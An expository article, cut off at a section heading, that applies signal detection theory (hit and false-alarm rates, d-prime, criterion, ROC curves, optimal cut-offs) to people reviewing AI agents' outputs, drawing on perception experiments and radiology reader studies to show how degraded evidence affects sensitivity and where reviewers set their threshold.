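# How degraded evidence shifts human judgement when reviewing AI outputs

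## The reviewer's task in the terms of signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, in statistics and in psychophysics (the study of how physical events give rise to sensations). Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces its central idea to the nineteenth-century work of Gustav Fechner, who treated a sensation as a measurement with random error. Researchers have since used the theory to study X-ray reading, jury verdicts, lie detection and factory inspection. People who check the work of AI systems make the same kind of judgement. They have to accept or flag an output or a proposed action without being certain whether it is sound. Often their evidence is poor, such as a log too long to read through, an explanation with steps left out, or fluent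 text that may be wrong. Poor evidence can make faulty work harder to tell from sound work. It can also make the reviewer more or less willing to flag work, which is a separate effect and needs a separate measure.

Suppose a developer has told a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands for its user, to make a failing test pass. Partway through, the agent stops and asks permission to run a shell command that would delete a folder. The developer can see the command, a line or two of explanation, and some of what the agent did earlier. The folder may contain just temporary files or the only copy of last month's data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that a person reviewing such a request has to work out both what the command would do and whether it is part of the task. The developer can't rely on reading the finished code afterwards, because a deleted folder or an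 exposed password may leave no trace there.

The developer is the reviewer, and the "signal" to detect is a fault in the command. The command either has a fault or doesn't, and the developer can make one of two decisions, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags the command | Reviewer accepts the command |
|---|---|---|
| Command is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Command is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

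A correct rejection is the ordinary good case in which the developer lets a harmless command through. The name refers to rejecting the suspicion of a fault. Two proportions describe the whole table: the hit rate, H, is the share of faulty commands that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound commands that the reviewer flags. The miss rate is therefore 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

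Both rows matter, but data on real approvals usually don't separate harmful actions from harmless ones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure is self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not intend their sample to be representative. It also doesn't show how many of the quick approvals were misses, because approving a harmless action, such as a file listing, counts as a correct rejection even without close review.

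### Evidence on a line, and a cut-off

The model simplifies by combining everything the developer notices about the command (the path, the explanation, a memory of what that folder was for) into a single quantity, which one can think of as how suspicious the command looks. Each command then has a position on a line from "looks fine" to "looks wrong".

Faulty commands land further along the line on average, but some sound commands look alarming and some faulty ones look routine. A plot of how often sound commands land at each position forms a hump, and faulty commands form a second hump further to the right. The standard model treats both humps as normal distributions, or bell curves, with the same width. Where they overlap, a given degree of suspicion could have come from either kind of command.

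This overlap can occur even when people perceive the evidence clearly. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, give the example of guessing a person's sex from a height of five feet six. The number is easy to read, but the guess is uncertain because men's and women's heights overlap. Similarly, a developer can read every character of a shell command and still be unsure about it.

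The last ingredient is a cut-off, called the criterion in signal detection theory. The reviewer flags any command that looks more suspicious than the cut-off and accepts the rest. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the noise distribution (sound commands, here) has a mean of 0, the signal distribution has a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0.5. The hit rate is the share of the signal distribution above the cut-off, 93.32%, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the noise distribution above it, 30.85%. Both rates fall as the cut-off rises. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, the reviewer has to reduce the overlap between the distributions, either by getting better evidence or by reading the same evidence better.

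In practice nobody can see the humps. One observes H and F and works backwards, using the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the two means:

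c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For a reviewer who flags 80% of faulty commands and 20% of sound ones, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, and c is −½(0.84 − 0.84), or 0, so the reviewer favours neither flagging nor passing. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag, and one with a negative c is inclined to flag. In the case from Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell faulty commands from sound ones, whatever the cut-off.

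The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This can easily happen in a short test with few planted faults. Wixted recommends treating a perfect score on N items as (N − 0.5)/N, so that 25 hits out of 25 count as 98%.

### The ROC curve, and why accuracy misleads

If the reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms changes only the cut-off, with the same skill and evidence, both rates change. At c = 1, the hit rate falls to about 44% and the false-alarm rate to about 3%. At c = −0.5, they rise to about 91% and 37%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Each level of sensitivity has its own curve, and changing the cut-off moves the reviewer along it.

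The area under the curve (AUC) is a second measure of sensitivity. It is the probability that a reviewer shown one faulty and one sound command side by side picks out the faulty one. It ranges from 0.5 for a reviewer who cannot tell them apart to 1 for one who always can, and is about 0.88 for the reviewer above.

Percentage correct is not stable in this way. The table below shows this reviewer's results for 1,000 commands, 50 of them faulty, with d′ at 1.68 throughout.

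| Cut-off | Faulty commands flagged (of 50) | Sound commands flagged (of 950) | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = −0.5 | 46 | 348 | 65% |
| c = 0 | 40 | 190 | 80% |
| c = 1 | 22 | 31 | 94% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The score rises as the reviewer catches fewer faults, and it is highest for someone who has stopped reviewing. This is partly because faults are scarce here, but the score can mislead even when faulty and sound outputs are equally common. Wixted imagines a memory test with 25 faces the participant has already seen and 25 new ones. One participant gets 84% of each kind right. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, for an overall score of 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in how readily they say "old", yet most people would conclude that the first has the better memory.

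The hit rate alone is an even worse measure, because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to tests of how well job candidates check AI-drafted work in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They note that scoring only hits rewards suspicion, and they include true but surprising statements among the planted errors so that false alarms count too.

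The distinction matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the radiologist L. H. Garland drew attention to colleagues who classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. They disagreed partly because they used different cut-offs, a problem that sharper film would not have fixed. Radiologists were then told to review all the images with a low cut-off, and then the positive ones again with a high cut-off.

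AI assistance can shift a reviewer's criterion without significantly changing accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But in the three designs that included a recommendation, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the unaided group, so these participants needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Prior knowledge was associated with higher sensitivity but did not protect against the shift. Each participant judged only ten sets in training and ten in testing, so the evidence for equal sensitivity is weaker than the evidence for a shifted criterion.

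### Where the cut-off ought to lie

The reviewer chooses where to put the cut-off, and instructions, incentives and time pressure all influence that choice. Where it should be depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Take a command that looks suspicious to some particular degree. Let p be the base rate, the share of reviewed commands that are faulty. If the developer accepts, the expected loss is proportional to p, times the likelihood of seeing this evidence from a faulty command, times the cost of a miss. If the developer flags, the expected loss is proportional to (1 − p), times the likelihood of seeing this evidence from a sound command, times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the loss from accepting is the larger of the two. Rearranged, that means flagging whenever the evidence is more than β times likelier under a fault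 than under sound work, where

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The costs here are relative to a correct decision. Peh and colleagues use a longer version that also assigns a value to each hit and each correct rejection, and it reduces to this one when those values are zero.

If faulty and sound commands are equally common and the two mistakes are equally harmful, β is 1 and the developer should go with whichever state the evidence favours. β rises as faults become rarer. If one command in a hundred is faulty and the mistakes are still equally harmful, β is 99, and the developer should let through even quite suspicious commands, since nearly all of them will be harmless. More harmful misses lower β. If wrongly approving a deletion does 500 times the damage of a needless interruption, the same base rate gives a β of about 0.2. The developer should then flag a command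 even if sound work is up to five times more likely than faulty work to produce one that looks like it. The same developer looking at the same screen can therefore be right to flag very reluctantly or very readily, depending on what is in the folder.

This is advice about where to place the cut-off, and people may not follow it, especially when faults are rare. β is the ratio of likelihoods at the cut-off, while c is the cut-off's position on the line. In the equal-width model ln β = c × d′, so if the stakes fix β, c changes when noise lowers d′.

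### When faulty cases vary more than sound ones

All of these formulas require the two distributions to have the same width, which is doubtful for AI outputs. Sound, routine commands tend to resemble one another, whereas faults range from the obvious (deleting a home directory) to the nearly invisible (one wrong character in a path), so the distribution for faulty commands is likely to be wider.

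d′ therefore changes when the cut-off moves. Suppose sound commands have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and faulty ones have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the cut-off at 0.5, a reviewer gets 75% hits and 31% false alarms, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.17. With the cut-off at 2, the same reviewer gets 37% hits and 2% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.67. The evidence and the reviewer's skill are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who trusted the formula would mistake greater reluctance to flag for greater skill at spotting faults.

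A single cut-off may also not be enough when the faulty distribution is wide. Its longer tail extends to the left as well, so a larger share of faulty outputs than of sound ones can fall at the far left of the line, where outputs look exceptionally clean. In theory, then, a very tidy record can be a sign of a fault, though whether reviewers meet such cases depends on the outputs.

Ratings can show whether the two humps differ in width, which plain accept-or-flag decisions cannot. If reviewers grade their suspicion from one to six, the five boundaries between grades serve as cut-offs, and each gives a point on the ROC curve. O'Brien and Feldman point out that if d′ differs between cut-offs, the widths are unequal. One can then use the area under the curve, which depends much less on the shape of the humps, or a version of d′ that allows for two different widths.

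### Human oversight as a detection task

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) proposed analysing human oversight of AI in terms of signal detection theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (*Minds and Machines*). Laws and ethical guidelines increasingly require such oversight in high-risk settings, and Langer and colleagues argue that it can reduce risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors. One should therefore ask what affects people's sensitivity to errors and what affects their tendency to report them. The proposal covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and it groups these influences by whether they come from the task, the system or the person.

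d′ can be calculated only if someone can say which outputs were faulty. A patient's later history may show whether a diagnosis was wrong, but Langer and colleagues stress that one has to choose a standard of fairness before calling a decision unfair. The developer's case is slightly similar, because whether a deletion went beyond the task depends on what the developer meant by the task.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, take the proposal further by asking what successful monitoring requires. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Failures of availability and noticing look like losses of sensitivity. Failures of interpretation can also involve the criterion, because Gaube and colleagues say that interpretation is influenced by the perceived costs of errors and interventions, and in the signal detection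 model costs affect the criterion. Their framework is conceptual, so it suggests where to look for changes in sensitivity and criterion but does not measure them.

Studies differ in what they count as a hit, so anyone reading further should check their definitions. Much of the research concerns reliance on AI advice and has its own vocabulary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts definitions in which over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In the terms used here, those are misses and false alarms. Other studies use the terms of signal detection theory but treat correct advice, rather than an error, as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of combining human and AI judgements across ten datasets, counts following correct AI advice as a hit and following incorrect advice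 as a false alarm.

Changing the hit from accepting correct advice to flagging a fault leaves d′ the same and reverses the sign of c. When people in those datasets initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right. Where it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases and switched in 20%. If accepting correct advice is the hit, these rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means reluctance to accept. If flagging a fault is the hit, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 66%, so d′ is again 0.43 but c is −0.63, which means readiness to flag. The rates are pooled over many people and tasks, so these figures illustrate the conversion and do not describe any one reviewer. The adjectives used for a criterion can also mislead. Stanislaw and Todorov call a low cut-off "liberal" because it produces many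 yes responses, which for a reviewer means many flags, while Peh and colleagues call a reviewer's criterion "too lenient" when it lets too much AI work through.

### Five ways for evidence to get worse

Evidence is degraded when it is noisier, weaker, less complete, more deeply buried or more slanted than what the reviewer could have had. O'Brien and Feldman simulated a machine with four gauges, each of which averaged 3 in normal running and 4 during a malfunction, with a standard deviation of 1.54. One gauge alone gives a d′ of 0.65. Ideally, d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent, equally good sources, so four gauges together give 1.30, and losing three of them halves it. People often fall short of that ideal.

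Added noise, such as a stream of unrelated warnings in a log, widens both humps, so faulty and sound outputs overlap more even though their averages stay the same. A weaker signal brings the averages closer together, as when a harmful command differs from a harmless one by a single character. When parts of the evidence are missing, the reviewer loses whole sources because someone has hidden them, delayed them or scattered them across systems. In the example of the four gauges, losing three would halve d′. When evidence is buried in volume, every cue is still in the record, but there is so much other material that the reviewer may not find it in the time available. Slanted presentation, through the choice, order or wording of what the reviewer sees, can make both faulty and sound outputs look safer than they are. If it shifts both humps by the same amount, the measured c rises just as it would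 if the reviewer had decided to demand more evidence.

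## How noise changes where a reviewer should draw the line

A noisier log or a less detailed explanation lowers d′. That alone changes the best place for the cut-off, even if faults are as common and mistakes as serious as before.

To see why, put the zero of the suspicion scale midway between the two means and count in standard deviations, so that sound outputs centre on −d′/2 and faulty ones on +d′/2. For an output at position x, the log-likelihood under a fault is −½(x − d′/2)² plus a constant. Under sound work it is −½(x + d′/2)² plus the same constant. The difference between them is simply d′x. The reviewer should flag when d′x exceeds ln β, so the best criterion is

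c* = ln β / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the same formula for an ideal observer and adds that base rates and payoffs have additive effects on the criterion. The effects add because ln β is a sum of logs. If one output in 100 is faulty, the rarity of faults contributes ln 99, or about 4.6, in favour of accepting. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, subtracting ln 10, or about 2.3, leaves 2.3. If a miss is 300 times as bad, subtracting 5.7 leaves −1.1, which favours rejecting.

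The base rate and the costs set a default, which is to accept when ln β is positive and to flag when it is negative. The weaker the evidence, the further the reviewer should shift the line in favour of that default, and halving d′ doubles the shift. With a d′ of 3, each extra standard deviation of suspiciousness multiplies the odds of a fault by about 20. With a d′ of 1, it multiplies them by only 2.7, so an output has to look very suspicious to overcome a strong default to accept, and few faulty outputs look that suspicious.

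The table works this through for 1,000 outputs, ten of them faulty. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | d′ | c* | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.76 | 77% | 1.2% | 35 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 72 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.29 | 4% | 0.3% | 99 |
| 300 | 3 | −0.37 | 97% | 13% | 220 |
| 300 | 2 | −0.55 | 94% | 33% | 505 |
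| 300 | 1 | −1.11 | 95% | 73% | 883 |

When a miss counts as a loss of 10, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1 still lets through 96% of the faults. Accepting every output unread would give a total loss of 100, and the ideal review reduces that by only 1. An auditor who saw only the hit rate would probably conclude that this reviewer was negligent. But flagging more outputs would increase the total loss under the reviewer's own values, because the extra false alarms would outweigh the extra hits. The remedy has to be better evidence or a different view of how bad a miss is.

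When a miss costs 300, hits hardly change as the evidence gets worse, but false alarms increase. At a d′ of 1, the reviewer stops nearly three quarters of the sound work. Here too, the review is only slightly better than its default, which is to flag everything at a cost of 990.

Much therefore depends on how bad a miss is judged to be relative to a false alarm, and people can easily disagree about that without noticing while the evidence is good. Suppose one developer thinks a wrongly approved command is 50 times as bad as a needless interruption, and an otherwise identical developer thinks it is 200 times as bad. At a d′ of 3, they flag 90% and 96% of faulty commands, respectively. At a d′ of 0.5, they flag 13% and 95%. With one fault in 100 commands, the default switches from approving to flagging when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the first developer approves by default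 and the second flags.

*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a drug study in monkeys, plots c* against d′ as a "line of optimal response" and checks how far the monkeys' actual criteria are from it. The same check would suit a human reviewer, since a criterion of 1 is much too cautious about flagging in some rows of the table above and not cautious enough in others.

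The formula assumes that the reviewer must either accept or flag the output. A reviewer who can open the full log or ask the agent for the contents of the folder can instead raise d′ before deciding, which will often be the best option when the evidence is poor. The formula also assumes that the reviewer knows how good the evidence is. Someone who doesn't realise that a log has lost half its entries has no reason to move the cut-off.

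### A cut-off that stays where it was

Suppose a reviewer flags every output whose raw suspiciousness is above 1.5, whatever the quality of the evidence. Sound outputs have a mean suspiciousness of 0 and faulty ones have a mean of 2. With a standard deviation of 1, the reviewer flags 69% of faulty outputs and 7% of sound ones. If the standard deviation doubles, the reviewer flags 60% of faulty outputs and 23% of sound ones, because the wider spread puts more sound outputs above the cut-off and more faulty ones below it. With ever more noise, both rates would approach 50%, whereas the ideal reviewer's rates would both approach 0 or both approach 100%.

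In raw units the ideal cut-off is

k* = μ/2 + (σ²/μ) ln β

where μ is the distance between the means and σ is the standard deviation. A cut-off of 1.5 was ideal at the start if ln β was 1, that is, if the evidence had to be 2.7 times likelier under a fault. Since the noise enters as a square, doubling it quadruples the distance between the ideal cut-off and the midpoint, from 0.5 to 2. The cut-off should therefore go from 1.5 to 3, which gives 31% hits and 7% false alarms.

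The measured criterion c then rises from 0.5 to 1 for the reviewer who adjusts and falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for the one who doesn't. The second reviewer's cut-off hasn't moved, but c is measured in standard deviations, and the standard deviation has grown. The fall therefore doesn't mean that this reviewer has become more willing to flag.

### The case for a single criterion

Experimental psychologists have argued for more than two decades about which of these reviewers people resemble. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* (Lee, Denison and Ma, 2023) traces the idea of a fixed criterion to Andrei Gorea and Dov Sagi, who asked people in 2000 and 2001 to detect faint patterns or small increases in contrast. The false-alarm rate for a pattern depended on whether it appeared alone or beside one of different contrast. Gorea and Sagi concluded that people looking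 at several things at once cannot keep a separate criterion for each, so they apply one to all.

An invented example shows the effect of using one cut-off for both strong and weak signals. Suppose the strong signal has a mean of 3 and the weak one a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 and ln β at 0. The best cut-offs are 1.5 for the strong signal and 0.5 for the weak one. A reviewer who has to use a single cut-off of 1 will catch 98% of the strong signals instead of 93%, but only 50% of the weak ones instead of 69%. The reviewer therefore misses more weak signals when strong ones are also present, even though the weak signals themselves haven't changed.

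In 2011 Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues applied the idea to attention. They divided a screen into four quadrants, and each diagonal pair showed either plain visual noise or a faint striped pattern in noise. A cue told participants which diagonal to attend to. Participants then said whether a pattern had appeared, sometimes on the cued diagonal and sometimes on the other. The researchers adjusted the contrast so that d′ was about the same in both cases. But c was still lower for the unattended diagonal, so people were more willing to report a pattern there. The difference persisted when the researchers paid participants for unbiased answers, and when they also gave feedback after every trial.

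Rahnev and colleagues explained this with a fixed cut-off. If inattention makes the internal signal more variable, the signal will cross that cut-off more often, just as doubling the noise raised false alarms from 7% to 23% in the example above. The explanation became influential in consciousness research because it seemed to account for people's feeling that they see a whole scene in detail while attending to only a small part of it.

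### Why the hit and false-alarm rates cannot decide it

Leonid Kontsevich and colleagues objected to the single-criterion argument in 2002. Gorea and Sagi had inferred the position of the cut-off from false-alarm rates, which is valid only if one knows how widely the observer's internal noise is spread. Nobody knew this, and the spread may have differed between conditions. Gorea and Sagi (2002) replied in the same journal, in *Reply to 'The unique criterion constraint'*, but several later experimenters changed their methods to avoid the problem.

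When the noise doubled from 1 to 2, the reviewer who raised the cut-off from 1.5 to 3 ended up with 31% hits and 7% false alarms. A second reviewer who kept the cut-off at 1.5 would have the same rates if the noise stayed at 1 and the signal weakened from 2 to 1. An observer who sees only accept and flag decisions therefore cannot tell the two reviewers apart.

Lee and colleagues put this in general terms. An experiment of the usual kind yields two numbers, d′ and c, and those depend on three unknowns: the distance between the means, the spread, and the raw cut-off. They then worked out which combinations fit the 2011 result. With d′ matched and more noise on the unattended side, c comes out lower there whenever

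k(unattended) < [σ(unattended) / σ(attended)] × k(attended)

Suppose the attended cut-off is 1.5 and inattention doubles the noise. Raising the cut-off in full proportion to the noise would put it at 3, and any unattended cut-off below 3 fits the 2011 data. People could have kept the cut-off at 1.5, or raised it to 2.1, in proportion to the square root of the noise. The data therefore show that people did not raise the cut-off in full proportion to the noise, but not whether they raised it at all.

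Lee and colleagues argue that an experiment must meet two conditions to settle the matter. First, the evidence must lie on a scale the experimenter knows, such as degrees of tilt, so that a cut-off has a definite place on it. Second, a person who wants to be accurate must have a reason to move the cut-off when uncertainty grows. Many standard tasks don't meet the second condition. If someone has to decide whether a pattern tilts left or right, and both are equally common, the best cut-off is upright however blurred the pattern is. A person who never moves the cut-off may therefore be either inflexible or correct.

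### A task in which the best cut-off moves

*Humans incorporate attention-dependent uncertainty into perceptual decisions and confidence* (Denison, Adler and colleagues, 2018) uses a task that meets both conditions. Participants saw striped patterns from two categories whose tilts were both centred on horizontal, with a standard deviation of 3° in the narrow category and 12° in the wide one. A nearly horizontal pattern therefore probably came from the narrow category and a steeply tilted one from the wide category. With perfect vision, the best boundary is about 5° either side of horizontal. As perception gets noisier, narrow-category patterns tend to look more tilted than they are, so the boundary has to move outwards, to about 8° if the noise has a standard deviation of 5° and to nearly 13° if it is 10°.

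Each trial began with a cue that directed attention to the right place on two thirds of trials, to the wrong place on a sixth, and to all four places on the remaining sixth. Four patterns then appeared for 80 milliseconds, and a second cue showed which one to judge. Twelve people did about 2,000 trials each. They had learned the categories from separate practice trials with feedback, but received no trial-by-trial feedback in the attention task.

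Denison and colleagues estimated the boundary separately for each condition and found that people placed it on average 7.5° further out after a misleading cue than after a correct one. Most participants showed this outward shift, but its size varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 7.8°. A model in which people took full account of their own uncertainty predicted the responses much better than a model with fixed boundaries. Models with simpler rules, in which the boundary moved with the noise or with its square, did at least as well, so people can adjust sensibly without doing the full calculation.

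This result may not apply to people in general. Denison and colleagues screened 28 people and invited the 13 for whom the cue affected accuracy enough to tell their models apart. They also suggest that both sides may be right about their own tasks. People may adjust a boundary that they can express as a definite feature ("is it tilted more than this?") but not one that concerns the strength of a signal ("is anything there at all?"). Much review of AI work is closer to the second kind of task, since a developer reading an agent's log is usually asking whether something in it is wrong and rarely comparing it with a known boundary. If this distinction holds, the best evidence that people adjust their criteria comes from the kind of task that is less like review.

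Other experiments added so much visible noise to the stimuli that the observer's internal noise hardly mattered, which also let researchers measure the observer's cut-off, or criterion, on a known scale. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, people in these studies usually moved their criteria in the right direction but not far enough, which left the criteria for clear and noisy conditions too close together. Researchers call this "criterion attraction". In one study, people who knew how the experiment worked came closer to the best criteria than people who did not. A few other experiments found nearly ideal adjustment.

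Lee and colleagues conclude that a strictly fixed criterion is hard to defend, but they leave open how far people fall short of the ideal. Denison and Ma worked on both the 2018 experiment and the 2023 critique, so the critique is not an outside judgement. Its algebra doesn't depend on who did it, though, and studies with added noise by other groups point to the same conclusion.

### How people find the cut-off in the first place

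An ideal reviewer knows the base rate, the consequences of each kind of error and the spread of the evidence, but real people have to learn where the cut-off belongs, and they keep relearning it. *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments* (Norton, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with ten people, who judged which of two overlapping categories tilted ellipses belonged to. The researchers spaced the categories so that d′ was 1 for everyone. In one version of the task, people gave their answer and then learned the correct category. In another, before each ellipse appeared, they rotated a line to show where they would draw the boundary, so the researchers could track the criterion from trial to trial.

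The categories stayed the same throughout a block, and over many trials people's boundaries converged on the best position but never settled there. The average error of 6.9° is weak evidence of this, because people who only had to match the angle of a line on the screen were off by about as much. Stronger evidence is that the best-fitting model overall was a running average that gave more weight to recent ellipses. People were behaving as if the categories might change at any moment. When Norton and colleagues made the categories drift in a second experiment with ten participants, people's boundaries lagged by only one to four trials.

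This habit makes sense in a changing world, but it complicates measurement. When a reviewer's cut-off wanders, the data mix results from different points on the ROC curve, and the usual formula underestimates d′. Suppose a reviewer with a true d′ of 2 spends half the time at c = 1 and half at c = −1. The pooled hit rate is 74% and the pooled false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives an apparent d′ of 1.28. The reviewer would seem worse at telling faulty from sound work than they really are, because they did not keep to one standard. If poor evidence makes people less sure where the cut-off belongs, part of any measured drop in sensitivity could come from this wandering.

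Norton and colleagues also recall an older finding that bears on the formula c* = ln β / d′. When base rates or payoffs make an extreme criterion best, people move towards it but stop too close to the neutral point. This is usually called conservatism, which here means reluctance to leave the middle, not reluctance to flag. Under the formula, the best criterion is most extreme when evidence is worst, so conservatism should harm performance most then. One proposed explanation is that people systematically misjudge probabilities and values, but Norton and colleagues did not test it in their experiment.

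Rats and pigeons seem to do better with enough practice. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) trained four rats to classify sounds as low or high. They varied which sounds were common and how often a correct answer earned a reward. In every condition, the rats ended up with criteria that earned them the most reward. A model built on the same principles also accounted for the behaviour of four pigeons judging shades of grey.

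The animals shifted their criteria after a reward but not when a reward was missing. The size of the shift depended on how uncertain the stimulus was, and the criterion they settled on depended on how reward was divided between the two answers, not on the total. But each condition typically ran for ten sessions of about 500 trials, and an animal that answered correctly usually found out at once. A developer who approves a command may learn weeks later that it did harm, or may never learn. If people also learn their criteria from outcomes, poor evidence in such work both changes the cut-off a reviewer should use and deprives the reviewer of the results needed to find it.

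*Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance* tested the link between noise and bias by asking people to identify letters under seven levels of visual noise, from none to very heavy. Either 80% of the letters were consonants and 20% vowels, or the reverse. The result in the title agrees with the formula, although it may seem to contradict the discussion above. A small amount of noise can help people perceive a signal that is otherwise too faint, an effect known as stochastic resonance. Where noise raises d′, the best criterion moves back towards neutral. With an 80/20 split and equally serious mistakes, c* is 1.39 at a d′ of 1 and 0.69 at a d′ of 2. The change in the best criterion therefore depends on how noise affects d′, which the amount of noise alone does not reliably predict.

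### The price of moving too little

Participants in these experiments judged stripes, ellipses, sounds, shades of grey or single letters, mostly within seconds and over hundreds of trials. None had to read a text and decide whether it was sound. People who review AI outputs may also adjust too little, but this is a conjecture by analogy. We can still calculate what would follow if they did.

If the noise triples in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with ten faults, d′ falls from 3 to 1. Three reviewers start with the cut-off that was ideal at the original noise level. One leaves it there, one moves it halfway to the new ideal in raw units, and one moves it all the way. The table gives each reviewer's hits, false alarms and total cost.

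| Cost of a miss | Cut-off unchanged | Moved halfway | Moved fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% hits, 23% false alarms, cost 263 | 22% hits, 4% false alarms, cost 116 | 4% hits, 0.3% false alarms, cost 99 |
| 300 | 73% hits, 35% false alarms, cost 1,149 | 87% hits, 55% false alarms, cost 937 | 95% hits, 73% false alarms, cost 883 |

Leaving the cut-off unchanged is worse in both rows than not reading the outputs at all. Accepting everything would incur a penalty of 100 in the upper row, and flagging everything would incur a penalty of 990 in the lower row. Moving the cut-off halfway recovers most of the loss.

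The effect of adjusting too little for noise depends on how harmful misses are. When they do fairly little harm, a reviewer who adjusts too little catches more faults than the ideal reviewer but causes more interruptions. An organisation that privately considers misses worse than it has stated might even welcome this error. When misses are very harmful, a reviewer who moves the cut-off half as far as the noise requires misses 13% of faults, and one who doesn't move it misses 27%, compared with 5% for one who adjusts fully.

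## What radiology readers do when images get worse

Reading medical scans resembles reviewing AI outputs more than judging stripes does. A radiologist searches a complicated image for a problem that may not be there, and other people act on the radiologist's conclusion. Researchers can also lower the X-ray dose to degrade the image by a measured amount.

A computed tomography (CT) scanner forms its image from the X-ray photons that pass through the body, and the number that arrive at any point varies by chance. A lower dose means fewer photons, which makes this variation, or noise, larger relative to the signal. In theory, noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so a quarter of the dose should give twice the noise. In *Comparison of low-contrast detectability between uniform and anatomically realistic phantoms*, Conzelmann, Genske and colleagues (2021) scanned a plain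 plastic phantom, an artificial stand-in for a body part. When they cut the dose from 5.6 to 1.4 milligrays, the noise rose from 12.8 to 26.3 Hounsfield units (HU), the units of brightness in CT, which is almost exactly the predicted doubling.

Radiation can cause cancer, so hospitals want the lowest dose that still shows disease, and many studies have examined lower doses. Researchers get images of the same case at several doses by scanning a phantom repeatedly, adding noise to a stored scan by computer, or asking patients to accept extra scans.

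### How a multi-reader study works

Radiologists call the person who judges an image a reader. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes the common study design, in which the same readers judge the same patients under each condition, in random order and without knowing who is ill. Some studies use a phantom, a test object scanned in place of a patient, and researchers know which cases are diseased because they added the lesions themselves. With patients, they rely on biopsies, later scans or a panel of experts.

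Readers may remember a case, so researchers often leave a gap, called a washout, before showing it again. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, which covers tests of decision-support software, found gaps ranging from a few hours to two months and cites a recommendation of at least two weeks. It also warns that readers' diagnostic criteria may change over a long gap. If everyone read the full-dose scans in March and the low-dose scans in May, a change in their criteria could be mistaken for an effect of dose. Mixing the doses within each session guards against this.

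Readers usually grade their confidence, which gives several points on the ROC curve. In many studies, they also make yes-or-no decisions, which show where on the curve they operate. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, pairs a graded score for each case with a yes-or-no decision on recalling the patient.

Ordinary ROC analysis counts a reader as correct for calling a diseased image diseased, even if they were looking at the wrong spot. Localisation ROC analysis counts a hit only if the reader also marks the right place. Free-response analysis lets readers mark as many places as they like, which suits scans with several lesions. But nobody can count the empty places a reader left unmarked, so there is no false-alarm rate in the usual sense and no way to calculate d′ or c.

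Confidence ratings also have problems. Mallett and colleagues studied ten radiologists who searched 107 patients' scans for colon polyps. The radiologists gave confidence scores only where they believed they had seen a polyp, so the statisticians had to enter a zero for every scan without a score. False positives were also rare, and for one reader who had only two, changing the scores on those two moved the area under the fitted curve from 0.84 to 0.96. Mallett and colleagues prefer to compare hit rates and correct-rejection rates. An area under the curve is therefore easier to trust when it is reported with the counts of hits and false alarms.

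### Small leaks disappear first

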